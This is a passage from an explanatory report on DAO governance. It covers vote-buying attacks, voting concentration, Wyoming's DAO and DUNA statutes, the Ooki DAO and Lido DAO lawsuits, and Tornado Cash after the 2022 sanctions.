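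Pahari and colleagues, who reconstructed the Compound vote, also reviewed the 28 incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues had collected. Ten involved buying or borrowing tokens to win a vote. Five of those ten failed, and in each failure a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At Venus, a lending protocol, a proposal to give a new group control of the treasury won most of the votes cast after its author promised supporters $29 million in tokens, but the developers canceled it. After the attack on Compound, its voters also appointed someone with a veto.

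Vetoes therefore protect a DAO's money by letting somebody overrule its members. Half of the 48 DAOs go further and vote on Snapshot, a website outside the blockchain. Voting there is free, but the result does not move any money by itself. In almost all of these DAOs, a multisig carries out the decision, and its key holders can decline. By contrast, 15 of the 48 had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal. Seven, including Uniswap, which runs one of the largest token exchanges, had all three weaknesses that the attackers used at Compound.

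### How few holders vote

Feichtinger and colleagues measured turnout in 26 large and small DAOs as of 31 March 2024, averaging the last five completed votes in each. About 5% of all tokens were used to vote. In most of these DAOs, tokens could be used only if their holders had assigned them to a delegate, or to themselves, before voting began. Only 34% of the assigned tokens were used.

| DAO | Share of all tokens that voted | Addresses that together held over half of all tokens |
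|---|---|---|
| Curve | 47.5% | 2 |
| MakerDAO | 15.1% | 16 |
| Compound | 5.1% | 12 |
| Uniswap | 5.0% | 10 |
| Lido | 4.1% | 10 |
| ENS | 1.5% | 1 |

Low turnout makes an attack cheaper, because the attacker has to outvote only the people who show up. Whether an attack is profitable also depends on what the treasury holds. Ampleforth's treasury was worth about five times as much as all the assigned voting tokens, even excluding Ampleforth's own token, whose price would probably collapse after an attack. In six of the 26 DAOs, at least one account held more unused tokens than everyone else had assigned for voting. The owner could have taken a majority by activating those tokens.

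In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) took a later snapshot, on 1 September 2025, of the 48 DAOs whose rules they had compared. In 39 of them the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. In the 36 that required registration, holders had registered an average of only 21% of the tokens in circulation. Owners had put many of the rest in exchanges and lending contracts to trade or earn interest.

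Some DAOs require voters to lock up their tokens, so that a buyer cannot vote and sell the next day. None of these DAOs in the sample had been attacked by someone buying tokens. But Curve, an exchange for stablecoins, gives the most votes to people who lock their tokens for four years, and few people want to wait that long. A service called Convex locks tokens for them and gives them a tradable substitute that still earns income. Convex keeps the votes, and by the time of the snapshot it had 53% of Curve's total. The high turnout at Curve in the table is therefore poor evidence that many people voted.

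### Why counting addresses misleads

The last column of the table suggests that ten holders would have to cooperate to control most of Uniswap's tokens, but the real number may be smaller. One person can open any number of addresses, so someone with a 51% stake could split it among a thousand addresses and appear to be a thousand holders. An exchange may also keep the tokens of thousands of customers in one wallet, and it can vote with them. In 2022 Binance, the largest exchange, registered its customers' Uniswap tokens for voting. It withdrew after an outcry and said it had made a mistake.

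Separate people can also act as one. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, give an example in which half of a DAO's tokens do not vote and small holders favor a proposal by two to one. Let the large holders have $w$ percent of all tokens. The small holders who vote then have $50-w$ percent, and their yes votes exceed their no votes by a third of that. To defeat the proposal, the large holders need

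$$w > \frac{50-w}{3}, \quad\text{or}\quad w > 12.5.$$

An eighth of the tokens can therefore overturn a two-to-one majority of everyone else who votes.

Their measure groups holders by how they vote and then asks how large the groups are. In the version they use for most of their results, the score is

$$-\log_2(\text{share of tokens in the largest bloc}).$$

Ten independent holders with equal stakes score 3.3. If seven of them always vote alike, the score falls to 0.5, although the number of addresses has not changed. People who never vote also count as a bloc, since they behave alike. The score therefore rises when inactive holders delegate their tokens to several people with different views, provided no delegate accumulates too many tokens.

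Fábrega and colleagues infer what voters want from voting records, since it can't be observed directly. They studied 34 DAOs, sorting holders into three blocs over every ten proposals. Uniswap's average score of 0.74 corresponds to a largest bloc with roughly 60% of the tokens. They also counted individual addresses and found that it took 28 to reach half. For Aave, a lending protocol, the largest bloc had roughly 69%, and it took nine addresses to reach half.

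These figures don't prove collusion. People may vote alike because a proposal is sensible, and the method always produces three blocs, however many factions there are. The researchers also caution that a score does not directly show whether one DAO is more decentralized than another. To test the measure, they compared Uniswap's informal first-round votes with its binding second round, which is supposed to follow a consensus. The score fell from 0.78 to 0.66, as they expected. But according to Pahari and colleagues' study of voting rules, the first round is free and attracts more small holders, so part of the drop may come from who voted.

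### Large shareholders have votes too

Defenders of token voting can point out that listed companies also have dominant shareholders and that most small investors ignore the annual meeting. Some companies also give founders extra votes. Intelligize's *Corporate Governance Rockets to Top of Shareholder Concerns* notes that SpaceX went public in June 2026 with unequal voting rights, and that more newly listed companies are doing the same. A founder with 9% of the tokens and a majority of the votes cast would not be unusual by the standards of listed companies.

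The reply undermines the claim that DAOs have no one in charge, since it compares them to firms with owners. It also leaves out the checks on a shareholder vote. Shareholders elect directors, who owe legal duties to the company and run it between meetings. If a shareholder won a vote to pay themselves the company's entire bank balance, the directors could refuse and other shareholders could sue. Beanstalk's code made the payment as soon as the votes were in. The attacker at Build Finance was anonymous and laundered the proceeds, so members had nobody to sue.

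Companies also withhold votes from shares they hold in themselves and from employees' shares that have not yet vested. In their study of concentration, Pahari and colleagues found that ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum, had allowed its treasury's tokens to register for voting, and that five other DAOs had allowed unvested tokens to do so. A company's articles normally cap the number of shares it may issue, but 19 of the 48 DAOs in the study set no limit on how many new tokens they could create, so a controlling group could dilute everyone else.

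Votes are also easier to buy in a DAO. Rossello, Balietti and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 230,000 individual votes in decentralized finance and found that voters who opposed the status quo would pay significantly more for voting power. These buyers may include reformers as well as raiders. The price of control depends on how many tokens are for sale and how many other holders are watching.

### When members take the money out

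Token holders can also vote to close a DAO. This makes financial sense whenever each token's share of the treasury is worth more than the token's price. At DigixDAO, the ether in the treasury was worth more than all the governance tokens combined, and holders voted to dissolve the organization and distribute the ether. In July 2022, Yam Finance tokens sold for $0.11, while each token's share of the treasury was worth $0.25. Holders voted on Snapshot to allow redemptions, and the project's team called for a second vote. A few months later, a binding vote allowed holders to cash out.

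Members of Nouns DAO found a way to leave without closing it. A large group split off into a new DAO with its share of the treasury, and each member could then withdraw their own part. The white paper for The DAO had promised a similar right in 2016.

Indexed Finance, which managed portfolios of tokens, gave up control of its remaining assets to protect them. It had been mostly dormant since a hack in 2021. In November 2023 someone bought enough of its tokens to try to seize the assets, but members narrowly voted the proposal down. Fearing another attempt, they proposed sending the assets to a contract that nobody could open. The next day, a second attacker proposed seizing the assets. This attacker had bought even more tokens, too late to vote on the members' proposal but enough to win the new vote. Both sides stood to lose everything, and they negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum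 transactions. The attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The members then voted to put the assets in a multisig controlled by former contributors.

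## Wyoming's statute for autonomous organizations

A DAO can move tokens by a vote on a blockchain, but to sign a lease, open a bank account or answer a lawsuit, it needs either someone who will act in their own name or a legal entity. In the United States, small businesses often choose the limited liability company, or LLC. State law treats an LLC as a legal person separate from its owners, called members. The company owns its property and makes its own contracts, and its creditors can ordinarily collect only from the company, so members risk only what they put in. Members can also write most of the company's internal rules, which suits a group that already has rules in code.

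People who do business together without choosing a legal form may count as partners, each liable for all the group's debts. Someone with $50 of tokens could then owe money for strangers' mistakes. Lawsuits over Ooki DAO and Lido DAO later tested this risk.

A Wyoming law offering DAOs the protection of an LLC took effect on 1 July 2021, according to the Wyoming Legislature's bill summary, *Decentralized autonomous organizations* (2021). *Wyoming paves way for DAO legal company status*, a commentary by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, called the bill the first of its kind. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement*, a DAO is a form of LLC, not a new kind of legal person. Its articles of organization, the founding document it files with the state, must declare it to be a DAO, and its name must identify it as one. The state's general LLC law applies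 wherever the DAO rules don't conflict with it, and a DAO needs only one member.

### Software as manager

The 2021 version of the statute let founders choose between a "member managed" DAO, run by its members, and an "algorithmically managed" one, run by the smart contract unless the founding documents provided otherwise. If the articles of organization didn't specify, the DAO was presumed to be member managed. A registration form from the Wyoming Secretary of State presents the choice as two checkboxes.

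The law also says that if a DAO's smart contract and its articles conflict, the smart contract prevails, except on the declaration that the company is a DAO and the identification of its contracts. This rule only determines which of a company's own documents takes precedence. It doesn't make theft lawful, though it might have appealed to people who argued in 2016 that The DAO's attacker had only done what the code allowed. Members also still owe each other good faith and fair dealing.

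Members of a Wyoming DAO have no fiduciary duty, meaning no legal duty to put the company's interests first, unless its governing documents add one. Such an organization can therefore lack the check that directors provide in an ordinary corporation when a majority shareholder tries to take the money. Members can leave only on the terms in those documents and, by default, forfeit their interest when they do. The DAO of 2016, by contrast, let dissenters leave with their share of the ether.

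Management by software alone did not last long. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) rewrote the main clauses the next year.

| | As passed in 2021 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who manages | The members or the smart contract | The members, alone or together with smart contracts |
| Which contracts people must be able to update | Those of an algorithmically managed DAO | All contracts that any DAO uses |
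| Articles that identify no smart contract | No grace period | 30 days to supply the identifier, then dissolution |
| No human in control | No rule | Dissolution |

The last change most directly affects ownerless firms. The dissolution section in force in 2026, which Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-114* (2026) reproduces, dissolves a DAO that is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. Any interested party can ask a court to apply the clause, and the judge must order dissolution if no human is found to be in control. A DAO also dissolves once every member has withdrawn. These clauses prevent a Wyoming DAO from using an arrangement that the law professor Shawn Bayern had proposed, in which an LLC loses its last member and carries on under an agreement that leaves software in charge.

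The chapter's definitions don't include "control". A founder with most of the votes plainly has it, but it is harder to say who has it in a DAO with ten thousand voters, none of whom could pass a proposal alone. On a strict reading, the clause would dissolve the DAOs that spread power most widely. A court could avoid that result by holding that the voters control the company collectively, and the chapter's provisions for management by members support this reading.

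### Where people can reach the company

Every Wyoming DAO must keep a registered agent, a person or firm in the state that accepts legal papers on its behalf. The Secretary of State's form also requires an organizer's signature, a contact person and an email address at which the company agrees to receive lawsuits.

The articles must include a public identifier for any smart contract that the DAO directly uses to run itself. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 54, Senate* (2023), a web address or the contract's address on the blockchain qualifies as an identifier. On a public blockchain, anyone with the contract's address can look up its balance and past payments. The DAO must amend its articles whenever the contracts or the identifier change.

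The rule that people must be able to update the contracts has the largest effect. A court can order whoever controls the updates to return money or stop a payment, but nobody could make an immutable contract obey such an order. The statute doesn't specify who must have this power. It may belong to the members, who vote on updates, or to a multisig or one founder. A founder who can replace the code may also be able to redirect the money. The clause covers every contract a DAO "utilizes", which might include another group's immutable token exchange.

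The statute does not give the state a private key to the organization's funds. A registered agent who accepts a court order cannot sign a payment to carry it out. A judge can punish members who disobey, but cannot move the tokens if they refuse to use their keys.

A DAO also dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no actions for a year. The rule removes abandoned companies, but it could also end one whose purpose is to hold money and wait. Ether left over from The DAO, for example, sat largely untouched for nearly ten years. The statute doesn't specify whether a contract's trades count as the company's actions. If they do, a company whose contract traded every minute without a vote might survive.

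### American CryptoFed

American CryptoFed DAO says it became the first Wyoming DAO on 1 July 2021, the day the law took effect. Its organizers, Scott Moeller and Xiaomeng Zhou, wanted to build a payment system that would spare shops credit card fees. Under the plan described in the DAO's *Testimony on the Clarity of DAOs Token Issuance* (2024), customers would pay with a token called Ducat, whose supply would expand or contract to keep consumer prices steady. A second token, Locke, would be limited to 10 trillion, and its holders would set the rules.

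In practice, one company held all the votes. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Digital currency ruling could bolster case for Wyoming based American CryptoFed* (2023), the only holder of Locke tokens in July 2023 was MShift, a mobile-payments company that Moeller had set up in 1999.

In September 2021, the company filed two forms with the SEC to register both tokens as securities, although Zhou has maintained that neither is a security. Two months later, the SEC opened proceedings to stop the first registration. SEC officials alleged that the company had made misleading statements and left out information the law required.

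The company tried to withdraw both filings in the summer of 2022. That June the SEC refused to let it withdraw one of them, and in November the agency opened a second case about that filing. In June 2023 the SEC rejected its own enforcement staff's motion to drop the first case, with two commissioners dissenting. The SEC's docket page, *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-21243*, lists six extensions of the deadline for deciding the second case.

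Both cases ended on 2 February 2026. In its *Order Dismissing Proceedings* (2026), the SEC cited changes in crypto regulation and reversed its earlier refusals. It let the company withdraw one form and held that the withdrawal of the other had taken effect when filed in July 2022. The commission took no position on whether the tokens are securities, so that question was still open under federal law after more than four years.

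In November 2023 the company asked Wyoming's Secretary of State, whose office both registers DAOs and enforces the state's securities law, whether it could give Locke tokens to contributors in Wyoming free of charge. When the office declined to answer, the company asked legislators to change the law so that a refusal to answer would count as a decision not to take action.

The company based its case on the test that the SEC had applied to The DAO. It argued that contributors would not be investing because they would pay no money for their tokens. It also relied on the DAO statute, arguing that if members owe the company no fiduciary duty, a token holder can't reasonably expect anyone else to work for the holder's profit. The second argument is weak because investors often count on a founder's work without having a legal right to it, as the SEC found The DAO's buyers had done.

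On 6 March 2026, state judge Benjamin Burningham barred American CryptoFed DAO from issuing Locke tokens without first registering them as securities. The Wyoming Secretary of State's office announced the ruling in *Secretary of State Applauds Wyoming District Court's Decision Granting Summary Judgment* (2026). The company's *Regulatory Clarity for Intrastate Token Issuance by Wyoming DAOs and DUNAs* (2026) says the judge treated even receiving tokens as an investment, and calls this self-contradictory.

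American CryptoFed DAO appealed. Its brief, summarized in the company's *Due Process Violations by the Wyoming Secretary of State's Office* (2026), also accuses the office of enforcing the law without fair notice. The Wyoming Supreme Court's *Order Setting Cases for Oral Argument* (2026) scheduled the hearing for 9 September 2026.

The company has described its position as a Catch-22, since a DAO cannot start operating through smart contracts until it issues tokens, and issuing them may break securities law. Registration as a DAO settled the company's legal form but did not settle whether it could sell tokens. Registration also meant that the state could sue the company by name and that its organizers would have to obey an injunction.

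### A nonprofit with a hundred members

Securities law was a problem for the LLC form in general. Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, told Fortune (2024) that regulators and courts generally consider membership interests in an LLC to be securities. In a DAO organized as an LLC, the tokens are the membership interests.

Wyoming's alternative is the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. The law creating it took effect on 1 July 2024, according to the Wyoming Legislature's *Unincorporated nonprofit DAO's* (2024). DAOs including Uniswap have adopted the form, and American CryptoFed DAO told legislators in May 2026 that it was converting to one.

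A DUNA needs at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose. Their agreement doesn't have to be written, because a court can infer it from their conduct. Unless the association's rules provide otherwise, anyone who acquires a token that carries voting rights becomes a member. Since July 2026, under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), a DUNA that falls below 100 members generally becomes an ordinary unincorporated nonprofit association if it qualifies as one.

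The hundred-member minimum refers to persons, so someone who splits a stake among a hundred addresses does not meet it. When holders are pseudonymous, though, an outsider may have trouble telling whether the addresses belong to one person or a hundred. The minimum also does not prevent one member from holding nearly all the votes.

A DUNA may run a profitable business, but it must use the profits, or set them aside, for its nonprofit purpose. It cannot pay dividends, but it may pay members reasonable compensation for services, including voting, and may buy back their membership interests if its rules allow. MakerDAO has long rewarded its holders by buying tokens on the market, although a DUNA would have to reconcile such purchases with its nonprofit purpose. When a DUNA closes, whatever is left after its debts are paid goes to the members in proportion to their interests, unless its rules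 or other laws direct the property elsewhere.

A DUNA has more freedom over its code than a Wyoming LLC, since its rules may make its software fully immutable. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, it also has "perpetual existence" unless its rules set an end. It may appoint administrators to carry out tasks at the members' direction. A DUNA comes closer than a Wyoming LLC to having no owner, because its members can vote but have no right to dividends. It still needs members to make decisions and cannot exist without them.

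Members of a DUNA are not liable for its contracts or for harm it causes merely because they are members, and a judgment against the association is not by itself a judgment against them. Someone who sues a DUNA must first try to deliver the papers to its agent or an administrator. If neither can be reached, the plaintiff may deliver them to any member, including a token holder who has never voted.

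## Ooki DAO and Lido DAO in court

Two lawsuits in the federal court for Northern California, against Ooki DAO and Lido DAO, raised the problems of how to serve a DAO with legal papers and then how to find someone who can pay. Before a US federal court can exercise power over a defendant, the plaintiff must deliver the summons and complaint, a step called service of process. A company receives these papers through an officer or a registered agent, but a DAO that has never registered anywhere may have neither. It also has no register of members, only a list of blockchain addresses that changes whenever someone sells a token.

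### A trading platform changes hands

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran bZeroX, a company whose smart contracts let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. A customer put up collateral, took a larger position, and gained or lost as one token's price moved against another's. The company held administrator keys that let it update the code, suspend trading and direct customers' funds.

In the United States, most trading of this kind must take place on an exchange registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and firms that take customers' orders must check who they are. bZeroX had not registered and made no such checks. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders would vote on how to use the keys. According to the CFTC (2022), the founders told their community that this would make the operation "enforcement-proof". Trading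 continued as before, and the fees went into the DAO's treasury. Holders voted to change the name and to spend treasury money on marketing, development and legal expenses.

On 22 September 2022 the CFTC announced a $250,000 settlement with bZeroX and its founders, Bean and Kistner, and sued Ooki DAO the same day. The settlement held the founders liable for running bZeroX. It also held them liable for what the DAO did afterwards, because they had voted their tokens and so counted as members. The law firm Paul Hastings' *Voter Beware* points out that this second finding was negotiated in a settlement, not decided by a judge.

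### Papers through a chat box

Ooki DAO had no office, no mailing address and nobody named to accept legal papers (Mondaq, *CFTC Delivers Notice to Ooki via Chat Box*). The CFTC therefore sent the complaint through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge Orrick (2022) approved this method on 3 October.

Four outside groups asked Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to reconsider. They were the advocacy group DeFi Education Fund, a community of lawyers and programmers called LeXpunK, and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. He answered them on 20 December in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022).

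Some objectors argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing the internet. Orrick replied that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for what it did with the administrator keys, and that token holders now controlled the same keys. His answer does not extend to an immutable contract, which has no such keys.

The objectors also denied that Ooki DAO was an "unincorporated association", which in California means two or more people who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. They pointed out that token holders came and went and voted against one another. Orrick thought that people who hold a voting token have consented to help govern, even when they lose a vote. Andreessen Horowitz cited rulings that street gangs are not associations because they have no lawful purpose, but running a commodity exchange is lawful if the operator follows the rules. California courts also ask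 whether fairness requires them to recognize a group as a legal entity. Orrick concluded that fairness did require it, since the trading platform was unregistered and "someone must be responsible".

The CFTC's *Plaintiff's Consolidated Opposition to Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) noted that if the objectors were right that a DAO is not an association that people can sue, a DAO could not sue anyone either, even someone who had robbed it.

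The narrowest objection came from the DeFi Education Fund, which argued that the CFTC had not shown that a message in the chat box would reach the holders who voted. There was good evidence that at least some of them knew about the lawsuit. On 28 September the DAO's official Twitter account confirmed that it had received the complaint and said that the forum was discussing whether to respond. Some holders may have missed both the tweet and the forum discussion, but a plaintiff who sues an association does not have to serve every member.

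At a hearing on 7 December, the CFTC mentioned for the first time that Bean and Kistner still held tokens and lived in the United States. Five days later, in the *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (2022), Orrick told the agency to serve them as well. He ruled on the objections only after it had done so. The case is therefore weaker support for serving a DAO through a chat box alone when its founders are anonymous.

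### The dissent over voters

One CFTC commissioner had voted against both actions. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger*, Mersinger (2022) agreed that bZeroX had broken the law and that DAOs must obey it too. But she objected to the CFTC counting all voters as members and holding members personally liable.

Mersinger imagined two people, A and B, who hold tokens in a DAO that breaks commodities law. If the DAO holds one vote, on something unrelated to that law, and only A votes, then only A becomes liable for the violations. Someone who votes to bring the DAO into line with the law takes on the same risk. Mersinger also thought the legal authority was weak. The CFTC had relied on two contract disputes and a case about a broken leg, all between private parties, to support government penalties.

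She would have charged Bean and Kistner with aiding and abetting, which requires knowing about the wrongdoing and intentionally helping. They had set up the DAO to run the same platform and kept promoting it. The charge ties liability to what a person did and avoids the arbitrary difference between A and B. It is less useful for ordinary claims, such as an unpaid contractor's, because it depends on a violation of commodities law.

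The CFTC told the court that its suit sought nothing from individual holders, but Katten's *Holders of DAO Governance Tokens Beware* cited the two actions as a reason not to vote at all. Holders who follow that advice lower turnout, which makes their DAO easier to take over.

### A judgment against an absent defendant

The objectors had warned that nobody would appear for Ooki DAO and that the CFTC would win by default. Orrick answered that the DAO knew about the case, so not appearing would be a strategic decision. The DAO did not appear, and the court entered a default judgment, accepting the facts in the complaint as true without anyone having challenged the CFTC's evidence.

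In the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), dated 8 June, Orrick ruled that the Commodity Exchange Act applied to Ooki DAO because the Act covers any "person", a term that includes associations. The court had jurisdiction partly because Kistner had acted for the DAO and Bean had advertised its platform while both were in the United States.

According to the CFTC (2023), the court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and permanently banned the DAO from trading and from registering with the agency. The court also ordered the DAO's website shut down, and the order applied to any company that hosted the site or registered its domain name. The Block's *CFTC wins Ooki DAO case* (2023) adds that the DAO had to stop doing business in the United States.

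Hosting companies and domain registrars have addresses and usually obey court orders, so they were easier to reach than the token holders. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO* notes that the order did not require anyone to shut down the protocol itself, which ran on smart contracts. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* doubted that the CFTC could easily collect the penalty, because it is hard to connect governance tokens to real people. The court could not vote on the holders' behalf to pay it from the treasury, though they could have done so themselves, as they had voted to release treasury money before.

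### Lido DAO and its investors

Lido pools its customers' ether and stakes it through operators called validators. Lido keeps 5% of the rewards, the validators get 5%, and customers get the rest. Three founders started Lido in 2020 and created a billion governance tokens, called LDO. They put 36% in Lido's treasury and divided the rest among themselves and early investors.

Andrew Samuels bought about 132 LDO on an exchange in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss that June. In December he sued Lido, arguing that LDO was a security it should have registered. The founders were abroad or hard to find, so he also sued four investment firms as Lido's alleged partners. Lido did not respond. A company called Dolphin CL appeared in its place and argued that Lido was only software, which anyone could copy and run.

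In *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Judge Vince Chhabria (2024) rejected that argument on 18 November. At this stage of the case, he had to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint were true. The complaint described an organization that made decisions by token vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. Dolphin replied that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity, which Chhabria called circular. It made no difference that others could copy the code, because Samuels was suing the people behind one particular version of it.

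Chhabria held that Lido could be a general partnership. None of the four firms had sold Samuels his tokens, so each stayed in the case only if the complaint gave reason to think the firm was a partner in Lido.

| Investor | Alleged purchase | Alleged part in running Lido | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 100 million LDO, a tenth of the supply | Guided Lido's development and contributed code | Stays |
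| Andreessen Horowitz | $70 million of LDO | Said it would take part in governance and gave an opinion on Lido's focus | Stays |
| Dragonfly | $25 million of LDO, then more | Voted for Lido to sell it more tokens and said it wanted to be more active | Stays, as "a closer call" |
| Robot Ventures | An unknown share of a 30-million-LDO sale | None, though a co-founder praised Lido | Leaves |

Samuels may ask to bring Robot Ventures back if evidence shows that it helped govern Lido. Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz took part in the earlier Ooki case only as outside objectors. In its brief in that case, the CFTC quoted a warning from Andreessen Horowitz's guide for DAOs that operating without a legal entity gives no protection from responsibility.

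The firms also argued that Lido had not sold Samuels anything, because he bought from someone else on an exchange. Chhabria answered that the law covers those who solicit a purchase, and Lido had allegedly worked to get LDO listed and then promoted it.

After the ruling, the three remaining firms faced discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Chhabria let it begin immediately and called a conference for 6 December 2024 to schedule the rest of the case. He had not found anyone liable. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, cautioned that the plaintiff's case might still fail.

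### The partnership argument

The argument against Lido's investors has four steps.

1. *Two or more people act together.* California law ordinarily lets a new partner join only if all the others agree, whereas anyone can buy LDO. Chhabria noted that partners can change this rule, even by an unspoken agreement, and that the founders may have done so by designing Lido around tradable tokens.

2. *They carry on a business for profit as co-owners.* Lido charges fees and, according to the complaint, plans to distribute them to holders. The firms objected that nobody had agreed to share profits and losses, but in California profit sharing is evidence of a partnership and not a requirement. Nor must each partner control the business, as long as each has a right to take part in running it.

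3. *They have not chosen another legal form.* A partnership arises whether or not the people intend one. Lido's founders had set up companies to run a website, but the companies' own documents denied that they controlled Lido. A suitable company form, such as the one in Wyoming's statute, would have broken the argument here.

4. *Partners answer for the partnership's debts.* Each is liable for the whole amount unless they have agreed otherwise. If a partnership of three owed $643,542 and two of the partners could not be found, the third would have to pay all of it and then try to recover the others' shares.

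The second step is the hardest to establish for a DAO with thousands of holders, because owning a token does not clearly amount to carrying on a business.

The cases differ on whether someone who holds a few tokens and never votes belongs to the DAO. Under the CFTC's settlement, only holders who voted were members. In his order on service, Orrick wrote that holders who don't vote still seem to belong, because the point of holding a token is to be able to vote. Samuels claimed only that the partners were those able to take a meaningful part in Lido's business, which leaves out most small holders. Chhabria left open whether the evidence would show a smaller group, such as the founders alone, or a larger one that included every holder. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case about Ooki DAO under its earlier name, another California court had let a negligence claim proceed on a broader theory than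 Samuels's of who the partners were.

The small holder has the better argument under the partnership rule, because someone who only buys and waits is acting like a passive shareholder. When the firms suggested that Samuels had himself become a partner by buying LDO, Chhabria found nothing in the complaint showing that he had helped run the business. A large holder who stays silent is a harder case, because a firm with a tenth of the tokens could influence votes whenever it chose. Robot Ventures left the lawsuit because the complaint described only a purchase, but the size of that purchase was unknown.

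Goldman's blog warned that a later buyer who became a partner might face almost unlimited liability for what the DAO had already done. That may be too pessimistic, since Chhabria noted that California law may protect new partners from liability for acts committed before they joined.

If every holder who ever voted sold their tokens while the contracts kept charging fees, the former voters would probably still be liable for earlier debts. In the Ooki case, Orrick treated the DAO as the people who held tokens during the period of the alleged violations and considered it irrelevant that they could sell later.

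It is less clear who is responsible for what the contracts do after the voters leave. If the remaining holders could still use administrator keys, a court might follow Orrick and treat their silence as a choice about how to govern, but it would be harder to show that they were carrying on a business together. If there are no keys and nothing left to vote on, a plaintiff couldn't use the partnership argument to identify anyone responsible. The plaintiff would have to pursue people outside the DAO, such as whoever runs its website or wrote its code, as US prosecutors did in the Tornado Cash case.

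## Tornado Cash after the 2022 sanctions

Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that hides who paid whom, is the strongest case of a service whose core nobody can stop. Programmers including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov released it in 2019 and gave up control of its central contracts a year later. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions in August 2022, it could act against the people and companies around those contracts, but there was nobody it could order to switch them off.

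### A pool without a key

Ethereum's ledger is public, so anyone who knows a person's address can look up that person's payments. A mixer hides the link between deposits and withdrawals by pooling many people's money. In *Van Loon v. TREA*, an appeal over the sanctions, Judge Don Willett (2024) uses the example of a pool for deposits of 100 ether. A customer sends 100 ether to the pool's smart contract, gets a password, and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a different address. The ledger shows both payments but not that they are connected.

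The privacy comes from having many customers in the same pool. With only one customer, the link between deposit and withdrawal is obvious, but if the pool holds five equal deposits, an observer with no other clue has a one-in-five chance of matching a withdrawal to the right one.

Some customers had ordinary reasons to use Tornado Cash. Tyler Almeida used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would target him. Kevin Vitale used it after someone linked his cryptocurrency to his physical address. Thieves also used mixers. According to figures in Willett's opinion, nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to money laundering. North Korea put more than 65% of its illicit cryptocurrency through mixers in 2021, up from 21% in 2019.

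At first the developers could update the pools' code. In 2020 they gave up that power in what they called a "trusted setup ceremony", with more than 1,100 participants. At least twenty contracts, including the pools, became immutable, so the developers could no longer fix a mistake in the pools or refuse a customer.

### The parts that people still ran

After the ceremony, the developers announced a DAO and a governance token called TORN. About 1.5 million TORN were in circulation in 2024. Holders could vote only if they locked their tokens in a governance contract, and most never did. Voters could start new projects and change some optional features, but they had no power over the pools.

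Third parties called relayers could help with withdrawals. A relayer paid the network's fee and deducted it, along with its own charge, from the amount the customer received, but never had custody of the money. For most of these withdrawals, a registry contract also collected a fee from the relayer and paid it to holders who had locked their TORN and could therefore vote. The pools themselves set aside nothing for the voters or anyone else.

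Customers also needed a way to reach the pools. Most would use a website to prepare a transaction and a company's server to pass it on to Ethereum. In May 2024, Bill Toulas reported in BleepingComputer what had happened to several of these services.

| Layer | Who could change or withhold it | After the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | Nobody, short of a change to Ethereum itself | Kept running |
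| DAO and TORN | Holders who locked their tokens | An attacker took over the DAO in May 2023 |
| Relayers | Their operators | Anyone who staked enough TORN could still join in 2024 |
| Website | Whoever maintained it | Online in May 2024 |
| Code repository | GitHub, the company that hosted it | Online in May 2024 |
| Companies that connect users to Ethereum | The companies | Most blocked deposits |
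| Validators | Each validator, for its own blocks | Some left out transactions involving listed addresses |

In May 2023, an attacker used a malicious proposal to take control of the DAO that nominally governed Tornado Cash. The takeover endangered the tokens that members had locked for voting, but it did not affect the pools because the DAO had no authority over them, and customers could still withdraw their ether. At Beanstalk, by contrast, a majority of the votes had been enough to empty the treasury.

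The companies that connect users to Ethereum were a more effective chokepoint, because many customers don't know another way to reach it. But a company that blocks deposits controls only its own servers, so a customer can send the same transaction through a different company, or run Ethereum's software at home and send it directly. If a pool holds a stablecoin, the company that issues the stablecoin can also freeze the tokens in the pool.

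The sanctions also threatened to drive away customers, and the privacy of the pools depends on having many of them. People with lawful reasons for privacy had the most to lose by using a blacklisted service, and each one who left made the remaining deposits easier to trace. The Treasury could therefore make the pools less useful even though it could not close them. According to the DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, Judith de Boer, the lawyer handling Pertsev's appeal, said at a 2026 conference that people were still using the contracts.

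### Transactions that validators leave out

Every deposit and withdrawal has to be included in a block, and the validators who choose each block's transactions can leave out any that involve a listed address. Allen and colleagues call a blockchain censorship-resistant if it stays available to users even when adversaries control some of its validators.

How much this kind of censorship matters depends on how many blocks it affects. Suppose that a share $q$ of blocks leaves out a customer's transaction, that these blocks come at random, and that every other block has room for it. The average wait is then

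$$\frac{1}{1-q}\ \text{blocks}.$$

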